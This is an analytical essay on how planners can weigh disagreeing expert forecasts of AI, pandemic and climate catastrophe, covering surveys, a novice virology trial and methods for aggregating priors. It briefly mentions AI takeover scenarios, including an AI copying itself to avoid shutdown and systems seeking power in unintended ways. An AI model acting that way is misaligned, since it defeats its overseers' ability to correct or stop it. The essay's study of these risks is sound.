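Selection of this kind can produce a large gap even if nobody learns anything. Suppose that, of 10,000 computer science students, 500 put the risk of AI takeover at 20% and 9,500 put it at 1%. If 10% of the worried students go into alignment research and only 0.2% of the others do, the field gains 50 worried people and 19 others. The median estimate among those who enter the field is 20%, compared with 1% among all the students.

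The 500 students might be right, and for good reasons. But they reached their estimate before they started studying AI risk, so a planner would be mistaken to read the field's 20% as the conclusion people reach after studying it. Better evidence would come from people who changed their minds after entering the field, or who studied the question without having chosen it. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration come fairly close to the second description, but the institute recruited them because they were skeptical. It found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

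Professional interest should lower some estimates. Machine learning researchers and virologists would lose funding, and perhaps whole lines of work, if governments decided that their experiments were too dangerous. That may be one reason why virologists in the COVID-19 survey rated a future pandemic caused by a laboratory accident as less likely than other respondents did. In Field's survey, people in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated.

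But the evidence for self-interest is mixed. Industry respondents were also the group that most firmly rejected the claim that safety work wastes time, which is unexpected if they were protecting their projects. About half the machine learning researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, although high estimates could lead to restrictions on their own work. And superforecasters, whose jobs mostly don't depend on the answer, gave lower estimates of AI risk than the specialists did.

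Self-interest, self-selection and knowledge are hard to tell apart as causes of disagreement because they often predict the same answers. A virologist who doubts that laboratories are dangerous may be defending a grant, may have chosen virology because the danger never troubled them, or may know how well the precautions work. Comparing virologists who alter dangerous viruses with virologists who don't would help, since both groups have the training but only the first depends on grants for that work.

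### A general outlook on danger

In the 2022 tournament, people who rated the risk from AI high also tended to rate biological and nuclear risks high. Knowledge of AI alone can't explain that, because it gives little insight into nuclear strategy. Something else about these forecasters must be raising or lowering several of their estimates at once.

The group medians show the same pattern. The specialists' estimates were seven or eight times the superforecasters' for extinction from both AI and nuclear weapons. If an outlook that specialists share causes this gap, planners can trust either group's comparison of the two risks more than its estimates of their size.

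The disagreement over engineered pathogens doesn't fit the general pattern. By the specialists' estimates, AI was only three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while by the superforecasters' estimates it was 38 times as likely. So few biorisk experts answered that this difference may reflect who took part. If not, biorisk experts and superforecasters disagree about something particular to pathogens.

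In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments help anyone predict the future. These differences in general outlook would affect a forecast about almost any unprecedented disaster.

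Other causes could produce the same correlation. The risks may be linked, as the LEAP experts argued, because AI is becoming involved in every other danger. Some people may also avoid writing very small numbers, whatever the subject. The institute noticed hints of a personality difference, since the skeptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, but eleven people on each side are too few to establish that.

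People's estimates also depend partly on their colleagues' views. Both groups said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks they mostly meant this as evidence, because a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. Whatever the reason, people in the same circle don't form their estimates independently.

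### What the two sides disputed

The collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. This is narrower than disempowerment because it excludes AI takeovers that people survive in comfort or in large numbers.

The two sides agreed that AI will become very capable. The skeptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would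 still require people.

The institute identifies four main points of dispute:

| Point of dispute | Discipline with relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| How long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant domain | Machine learning |
| How often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction | Alignment research |
| Whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI | Biosecurity and military studies |
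| How well society will respond to the danger | Economics and political science |

The right-hand column is a judgment about whom a planner might ask. AI specialists have the best evidence on only half of these disputes, so a panel of them alone would have to guess at the other half.

The gap comes partly from the 2100 deadline. The institute also asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and average self-reported well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one such outcome, and the skeptics gave 30%. These forecasts are closer partly because they include milder outcomes, but also because the skeptics spread their probability fairly evenly across the millennium, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. A planner who cares about the next few centuries but uses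 only the 2100 forecasts will therefore overstate the disagreement.

Events before 2030 are unlikely to bring the groups into agreement. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

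People who disagreed about the probabilities didn't always disagree about policy. Several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

### AI progress or its consequences?

Twenty-two people are too few to show whether larger groups disagree for the same reasons. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists and 52 AI professionals from 4,866 invited experts, so these respondents, too, were unusually willing to spend about eight hours on a survey.

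Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. The groups had similar expectations about progress. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% probability, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The groups differed more about the consequences of progress. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters and 5.3% for AI professionals. These differences were much smaller than the disagreement within each group.

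To find where the economists' disagreement came from, Karger and colleagues combined their forecasts into a single distribution. In effect, they picked a scenario at random according to its probability, then picked a forecaster, then drew an outcome from that forecaster's range. If Y is the outcome and S is the scenario, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

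The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread caused by differences between scenarios. Karger and colleagues split each term further into individual forecasters' uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters.

| Share of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labor force participation, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
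|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI and much less about how capable it will become. This contradicts an earlier analysis by Cunningham, who thought forecasters agreed on the economics but disagreed about AI progress.

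Economists disagree about AI progress, though the 0.3% may suggest otherwise. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. Their disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect fairly similar growth in 2030 in each scenario, with medians of 2.0% if progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. The method is limited because between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers were inconsistent and had to be left out. Two people may also have imagined different AI abilities when they read the same scenario, so some apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI.

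Catastrophe might depend more on the pace of AI progress than growth does. The LEAP experts' median risk by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two forecasters could accept both figures and treat any progress that isn't rapid as slow, but disagree about how likely rapid progress is. If one gave it a 6.7% chance and the other 20%, the lower and upper quartiles among Karger and colleagues' economists, their overall estimates would be about 2.5% and 3.6%, a factor of 1.4. Disagreement about the next few years of progress is therefore too small to explain an eightfold gap, and the forecasters would also have to disagree about what AI will do once it is capable.

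### The same divide over climate change

Natural scientists and economists disagreed in much the same way about global warming. For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed nineteen experts, including himself, about its likely effect on the economy, and called the difference between disciplines "enormous". Ten of the nineteen were economists, and eight of those worked mainly outside environmental economics. These eight put the potential for a calamity at about a thirtieth of what the natural scientists estimated. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), who are severe critics of Nordhaus's work, quote these details in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*.

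The gap was smaller for ordinary damage. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, fitted a curve to each discipline's best guesses, giving the fraction of world output lost at a given warming in degrees Celsius.

| Group | Fitted curve | Loss at 3°C | Loss at 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 0.0231 × T^1.57 | 13% | 38% |
| Environmental economists | 0.0218 × T^1.01 | 7% | 13% |
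| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 0.0022 × T^1.87 | 1.7% | 6% |

At 3°C the natural scientists' figure is about eight times the mainstream economists'. The thirtyfold ratio seems to be for the worst outcomes, so the disciplines probably disagreed more about disaster than about moderate harm, as the tournament's groups did about engineered pathogens. But only three respondents counted as natural scientists, and one of the climate scientists refused to estimate the economic damage because he thought a single global temperature was a very poor description of the climate. A survey's figures leave out people who think a question can't be answered, and their reasons may be as informative as the other respondents' estimates.

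Nordhaus considered how respondents' points of view influenced their answers. One economist told him that the existence of species had no bearing on the estimate, except where they might yield drugs. Another warned that losing genetic diversity could substantially lower incomes in the tropics. Nordhaus listed this disagreement as an interesting research topic, but Keen and colleagues complain that nobody in his tradition explored it over the next 25 years.

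Roughgarden and Schneider found that respondents who expected heavy losses placed more of them outside the market, in things such as species and ecosystems that national accounts leave out, which helps to explain the gap. Economists may also have more faith in adaptation. The Institute for Policy Integrity, which later surveyed economists who publish on climate, says that journalists and policymakers often portray economists as more conservative than scientists, possibly because economists concentrate on how markets adapt and what cutting emissions would cost. On this account, each discipline knew about a different part of the problem and gave that part the most weight.

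The divide changed the policy that followed from the estimates. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' curve into Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, the best carbon tax was about six times as high as in the original. Schneider was not neutral, since he was one of the climate scientists surveyed. But he and Roughgarden also point out that Nordhaus, in later work with the same answers, dropped the three highest and three lowest estimates before averaging. This routine step for removing outliers excluded every natural scientist who had given an estimate, because their estimates were all among the highest.

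## Which groups have forecast accurately so far?

When disciplines disagree, a planner can compare how accurately each has forecast questions that now have answers. None of those questions is about extinction, but some are about steps that could lead to it. Forecasters have predicted how well untrained people would do in a virology laboratory, when AI would match virologists on a difficult test, and how quickly AI and other technologies would advance after 2022.

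### A laboratory trial with novices

Between June and August 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site ran a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to find out whether language models help novices with the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

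Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety and how to use a language model, but no biology. For each task, participants received a goal without instructions and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the assessors didn't know which participants had used models.

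Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Across the core tasks and two supporting ones, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

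The trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core tasks, and recruited enough participants to detect a difference of that size. At the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

An attacker would have to do more than the participants did, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into one project. But participants couldn't study between sessions and had only eight weeks, whereas an attacker might keep trying for a year.

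### What forecasters expected from the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict wet lab skill uplift before anyone knew the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the outcome.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and models |
|---|---|---|
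| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated the novices, the virologists most of all. Their forecast was more than four times too high for novices without models and nearly eight times too high for novices with them. Chance in the trial can't explain errors this large. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are about 3% to 15% without models and about 2% to 13% with them. The superforecasters' 8% is inside the first interval and their 16% is just outside the second, but the virologists' forecasts are far outside both.

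The groups were wrong, but their ranking is less certain. The clearest contrast was between virologists and everyone else in forecasts for people with models, with a p-value of 0.065. If virologists didn't really differ from the others, a gap at least that large would appear in 6 or 7 surveys out of 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. For people without models, the same comparison gave 0.179. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts combined gave 0.727 without models and 0.239 with them, which is little evidence of a difference. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, in more than 75% of the samples.

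Another of their results also supports the ranking. They scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the most accurate fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that the top 15 of the 77 people included no virologists. But Parry and colleagues admit that the cutoff of one fifth is arbitrary. All 12 questions also concern the same trial, so a virologist who misjudged the novices probably got several questions wrong for that reason.

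The virologists predicted more accurately how much AI would help. Their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2. The estimate from the combined tasks was 1.4, although its range includes both. The virologists' main error was in predicting how well beginners would do without AI.

This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that judgment becomes reliable through practice with prompt feedback. Virologists learn within weeks whether their own experiments worked, and they train students, but they seldom see dozens of beginners work for two months without a teacher. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, because exaggerating what novices can do makes virology look more dangerous.

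Hong and colleagues, who planned the trial, made a similar mistake. After consulting experts and running pilot tests, they assumed 40.4% for people with models, almost the same as the virologists' 40%. They also cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of the interventions tested in social science experiments. But they were surprised by how well novices grew cells, since they had expected them to struggle with skills that students usually learn from a mentor. That surprise is hard to reconcile with their planning, which assumed that 53% of people without models would succeed at growing cells, close to the 55.3% who did.

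Part of the error may have been about AI after all. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examine the participants' conversations with the models and find that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the DNA task, where models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

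Rodriguez and colleagues also find that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the 5.2% may be out of date. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with those models. Other hands-on studies have been short or had ten participants or fewer.

### How the result changed estimates of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

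Parry and colleagues don't break this change down by profession, so it is unclear whether the virologists, who had the most to learn from the result, changed their forecasts the most. They do report it for the 15 most accurate forecasters, whose median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Those 15 started slightly below the rest, but the difference is small compared with the spread of answers, so forecasting the trial accurately evidently didn't go with a particular view of the danger.

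A modest change is reasonable because the trial concerns only novices, and trained biologists, states and careless laboratories could also cause an outbreak. The estimates also converged, but that doesn't show they became more accurate. The forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some may have moved towards the group.

When asked to imagine that a repeat of the study in 2026 would find a 25% success rate with models and 5% without, the forecasters raised their median outbreak estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. This increase is harder to explain, because the median forecaster had originally put the risk at 0.3% while expecting 27% of people with models to succeed in 2025. They may have been reacting to the fivefold gap between the two success rates, since their own forecasts implied a gap of only about twofold. Or they may not have worked out what their views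 on novices implied for the risk until asked. In the second survey, they expected a real repeat to find much lower success rates with models, 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### When would AI match virologists?

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to solve problems that arise in laboratory experiments. Its developers wrote its 322 questions with the help of 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

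In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey, experts and superforecasters predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most experts expected it between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent chose a date after 2030. The institute and SecureBio later found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, a few months after the survey, so the median forecast was off by more than five years. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the survey's thresholds, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

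Biologists can misjudge AI. Most of these experts knew laboratory biology, but that knowledge doesn't help predict how quickly language models improve. The superforecasters, who are generalists, did no better and also expected the change to take until about 2030. The institute didn't report separate answers from machine learning researchers, so we can't tell from the survey whether they would have come closer.

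Some of the error may have come from overestimating virologists. The institute measured how well the human teams did only after the survey, so respondents had to guess. Anyone who assumed that leading virologists would get most of the questions right would naturally have expected AI to take many more years to match them. If so, this mistake resembles the one about the laboratory trial, where forecasters also overestimated how well people would do.

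Participants in Active Site's trial had o3 from the first day and gained little measurable benefit from models, so the earlier test does not show that AI had made novices dangerous. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike experts, often can't spot a wrong answer and don't know what to ask next. Beginners do seem to benefit on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes that language models can enable people with limited biology training to perform at or above the level of experts. To judge how AI affects an attacker's chances, a planner therefore needs separate estimates of the model's knowledge, what a novice can get out of it, and what the novice can then do by hand, and a forecaster may be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

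### The tournament's first answers

The largest comparison of experts and superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the participants did. The questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and AI.

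The groups were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too small a gap to distinguish from chance. All the groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and a forecaster can score well on them without much insight.

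The groups differed more on AI, where both underestimated progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result on each of three language model tests, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
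| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

By Bayes' rule, each ratio in the last column is the factor by which that result, taken alone, should multiply a planner's odds that the experts understand AI progress better than the superforecasters. The same surge in language models drove all four results, so they aren't independent. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds should rise by a factor of about 3, whereas four independent results would raise them by a factor of about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). Even the experts thought each result less likely than not, so a planner has reason to prefer their view of AI progress but not to rely on it.

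On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters because they expected faster change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on AI, where this made them more accurate. These opposite results may partly explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall.

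The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That gain is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so on these questions combining many forecasts mattered much more than choosing which group to ask. But the combined forecasts only weakly outperformed the assumption of no change, and they didn't beat an extension of past trends.

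### Does short-run accuracy go with a view on extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared each group's median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so these results don't help a planner choose which long-run estimates to use.

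The tournament participants who were best at predicting other forecasters' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction, but those who were most accurate about real events did not. This weakens the argument for trusting the lowest estimates because skilled forecasters tend to give them.

Accuracy and beliefs about extinction could still be related despite a measured correlation near zero, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.2 × √0.25, or 0.1. With 169 participants, chance alone would often produce a correlation of about 0.08 in either direction, so the institute could easily miss a true correlation of 0.2.

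The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the odds that the experts are the better forecasters should rise ninefold. If he doesn't, those odds should fall by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09. Questions about unlikely events therefore provide little evidence about who forecasts better unless the events happen.

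The tournament's median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. By the same arithmetic, if people are still here in 2100, that outcome will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03 (0.9962 / 0.97).

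## How can a range of probabilities be built from several disciplines?

A planner with estimates from superforecasters, machine learning researchers, biorisk experts and other groups has to turn them into a set of priors. The planner could trust a single discipline or include every group. The planner could also ask each discipline only about its own step in the causal chain, weight experts by how well they answer test questions, or train a small team to hear the specialists and then judge for itself. Even with the same experts, these procedures can produce very different ranges and sometimes lead to different decisions.

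### When does the choice of panel matter?

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth but use up 0.1% of everything at stake. If the total at stake is 100 units and the probability of extinction is p, the expected loss is 100p units without the measure and 90p + 0.1 units with it. The measure is worthwhile if 10p is more than 0.1, which means the risk is above 1%. The measure is hypothetical, but the probabilities below are medians from the 2022 tournament.

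| Panel | Estimates | Worst expected loss without the measure | Worst expected loss with it | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.38 | 0.44 | Reject |
| AI experts | 3% | 3 | 2.8 | Accept |
| Both groups | 0.38% and 3% | 3 | 2.8 | Accept |

Adding the superforecasters to a panel of AI experts doesn't change the decision, because the worst prior is still 3%, but adding the AI experts to a panel of superforecasters reverses it. A planner who compares total losses in this way may become more willing to pay for protection as the panel grows, but never less willing.

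The choice of panel affects the decision only if the measure costs between 0.038% and 0.3% of the total at stake. Below that range, both groups' estimates would justify the measure, and above it, neither would. Planners can avoid a lot of argument by first working out the break-even probability and then checking whether any plausible change in the panel's membership would move the estimate across it.

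### One discipline or all of them?

A range of probabilities drawn from one discipline will leave out whatever that discipline overlooks. It is easier to produce, though, because the experts can all answer the same carefully worded question and nobody has to combine a virologist's number with an economist's.

In the December 2024 survey of machine learning researchers, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. Most of the other groups' medians for AI risk by 2100 fall inside that range, although the surveys defined the outcome differently. But researchers in one field may share a blind spot even when they disagree about the overall probability. In Nordhaus's climate survey, a panel of mainstream economists alone would have missed the natural scientists' much higher estimates.

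Admitting every group avoids that problem, but gives the most extreme group great influence. *Aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (2011), by the decision theorists Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, gives an example. If nine experts put a probability at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.4, the same as if nine had said 0.1 and one had said 0.4. A panel member who wants a measure adopted can also secure it by exaggerating.

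The defense of a wide panel holds for cheap measures but fails for expensive ones. A planner needs good grounds for calling a group's view unreasonable, and too much caution wastes little when the measure is cheap. If the true risk is 0.38%, buying the measure above wastes about 0.06 units, whereas rejecting it when the true risk is 3% loses 0.2. But if one group on the panel put the risk at 25%, the planner would pay up to 2.5 units for the same one-tenth cut in risk, and almost all of that would be wasted if the true risk were 0.38%.

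### Allowing a range of weights

Crès and colleagues offer a compromise between a single average and admitting everything. Each expert i has a set of priors Cᵢ, which may contain one probability or many. The planner chooses a set Λ of acceptable weightings, where each weighting λ gives every expert a share and the shares add up to one. The planner's own set of priors is then every average that these weightings can produce:

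C₀ = { λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ : λ ∈ Λ, pᵢ ∈ Cᵢ }

Suppose group A puts a risk between 0.1% and 1%, and group B puts it between 1% and 10%. A planner's combined range depends on how much weight group B may have.

| Weight allowed for group B | Planner's range |
|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.55% to 5.5% |
| Anything from 25% to 75% | 0.33% to 7.75% |
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 0.1% to 10% |

If the planner uses a single weighting of the groups, the remaining uncertainty comes only from the groups' own doubts. If the planner accepts every weighting, any probability that some expert considers possible stays in the set. By accepting some weightings but not all, the planner can give a larger group more weight and still express doubt about whom to believe.

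Their theorem assumes that the planner and the experts all use the maxmin rule and share the same values. The planner's set of priors then has this form if and only if the planner satisfies a condition they call expert uncertainty aversion. Roughly, if every expert thinks an option is worth at least as much as the average of some other options' values, the planner must think so too.

The reverse need not hold. One expert might be certain that the next ball from an urn will be black, while another is certain it will be red. Each expert values one of two $100 bets, on black and on red, at $100 and the other at nothing, so for both experts the average is $50, the same as a guaranteed $50. A planner who doesn't know which expert is right values each bet at its worst, which is nothing, and so prefers the guaranteed $50.

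The condition rules out keeping only the probabilities that all the experts accept. Groups A and B overlap at exactly 1%, so a planner who kept only the overlap would be certain that the risk is exactly 1%, although each group considers that figure the edge of what is plausible. Crès and colleagues describe a similar case and find the resulting confidence "poorly justified".

Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, gives another argument for the rule. He considers methods that must work whatever the experts believe, and in which the planner's valuation of an option depends only on the experts' valuations of it. Among these methods, only using a set of weights guarantees that the planner prefers one option to another whenever all the experts do.

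The planner doesn't need to see the experts' probabilities, because applying the weights to each expert's worst-case valuation of an option gives the same answer as building the combined set first. An intelligence agency could therefore tell a planner how bad it considers each option at worst, without revealing what it knows about attackers. This works only if the agency values the outcomes as the planner does, and experts who disagree about whether a peaceful AI takeover would be a disaster can't all meet that condition.

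To decide on the measure that is worthwhile if the probability is above 1%, the planner needs to know only the largest weight the AI experts may have. The weighted average of 0.38% and 3% exceeds 1% when the AI experts have more than about 24% of the weight. A planner who would give them at most 20% rejects the measure, and one who might give them 30% accepts it. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the planner still has to justify them.

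### A step for each discipline

Weighting experts' answers makes sense when they are all answering the same question. If a planner asks machine learning researchers, alignment researchers and security specialists about different steps toward an AI takeover, the planner multiplies their probabilities instead. The ranges below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have occurred.

| | Companies deploy systems capable of a takeover (machine learning) | The systems seek power in unintended ways (alignment research) | People fail to stop them (computer security) | Product |
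|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 4.7% |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18% |

The top of the final range is 72 times the bottom, although no discipline's own range is wider than a factor of eight. There may be no one in any of the three groups who believes either end. If the most worried member of each discipline accepted the middle figures for the other two steps, the highest total would be 8.4%, held by the security specialist. If the least worried members did the same, the lowest total would be 1.05%, also held by a security specialist. The maxmin rule would still base the decision on 18%.

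Critics can fairly object that 18% requires the most worried member of every discipline to be right. Links between the steps may also make this unlikely. For example, if AI systems often sought power in unintended ways, companies might notice early and guard against them better, so a high probability for the second step might go with a low one for the third. Asking each discipline for a range under stated assumptions about the other steps would remove some impossible combinations.

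The best reason to keep 18% in the range is that nobody on the panel has grounds to rule it out. The machine learning researcher who says 0.9 has no special knowledge of security, and the security specialist doesn't have any on how quickly AI will improve. A planner who finds the full range too cautious can weight the values within each step's range. If the lowest, middle and highest values for each step get weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the steps are independent, the combination that gives 18% has a weight of only 1 in 64. The middle 90% of the resulting distribution runs from 0.45% to 10.8%. But the planner has to decide separately whether to cut off the tails, because the maxmin rule doesn't cover that.

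Working step by step also helps a planner decide what to study next. If better evidence narrowed the security range to between 0.1 and 0.2, the total would run from 0.5% to 9%. Narrowing the machine learning range to between 0.6 and 0.8 would leave the total between 0.3% and 16%. With these figures, funding research on stopping a hostile AI system would reduce the uncertainty far more than funding another forecast of AI progress.

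### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the classical model, a way of weighting experts by testing them. He and two colleagues first proposed it in 1988, and Colson and Cooke (2018) describe it in *Expert Elicitation*. Analysts ask experts the questions the planner cares about, and also ask about quantities in their field whose true values the analysts already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

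Each expert then gets two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's stated uncertainty matches the true values. An expert who answers ten questions should expect about one true value to fall outside their 90% ranges. If the expert's probabilities are right, three or more will fall outside 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. The information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Accuracy scores vary between experts by orders of magnitude, while information scores vary by only about a factor of three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

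In a study of the American Great Lakes, nine specialists estimated what invasive species brought by ships had cost fishing and other activities, and also answered thirteen test questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to around one in a billion, and the person with the lowest score had given the narrowest ranges. A combination that gave all the weight to two experts scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 for an equally weighted average of all nine. The two methods gave similar medians, but the equally weighted ranges were about a third wider.

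The Great Lakes specialists were not unusual. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that only 87 of 320 experts scored above the traditional threshold of 0.05. They also cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with experience and publications but not with performance. So a planner who lets a discipline nominate its own members may get the most senior experts rather than the best performers.

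The weights seem to carry over to new questions, at least within a study. When analysts calculated weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest, the weighted combination beat the equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. Checks on the questions the studies were meant to answer are very rare, because observations later became available for only two of 45 earlier studies and for none of the 33.

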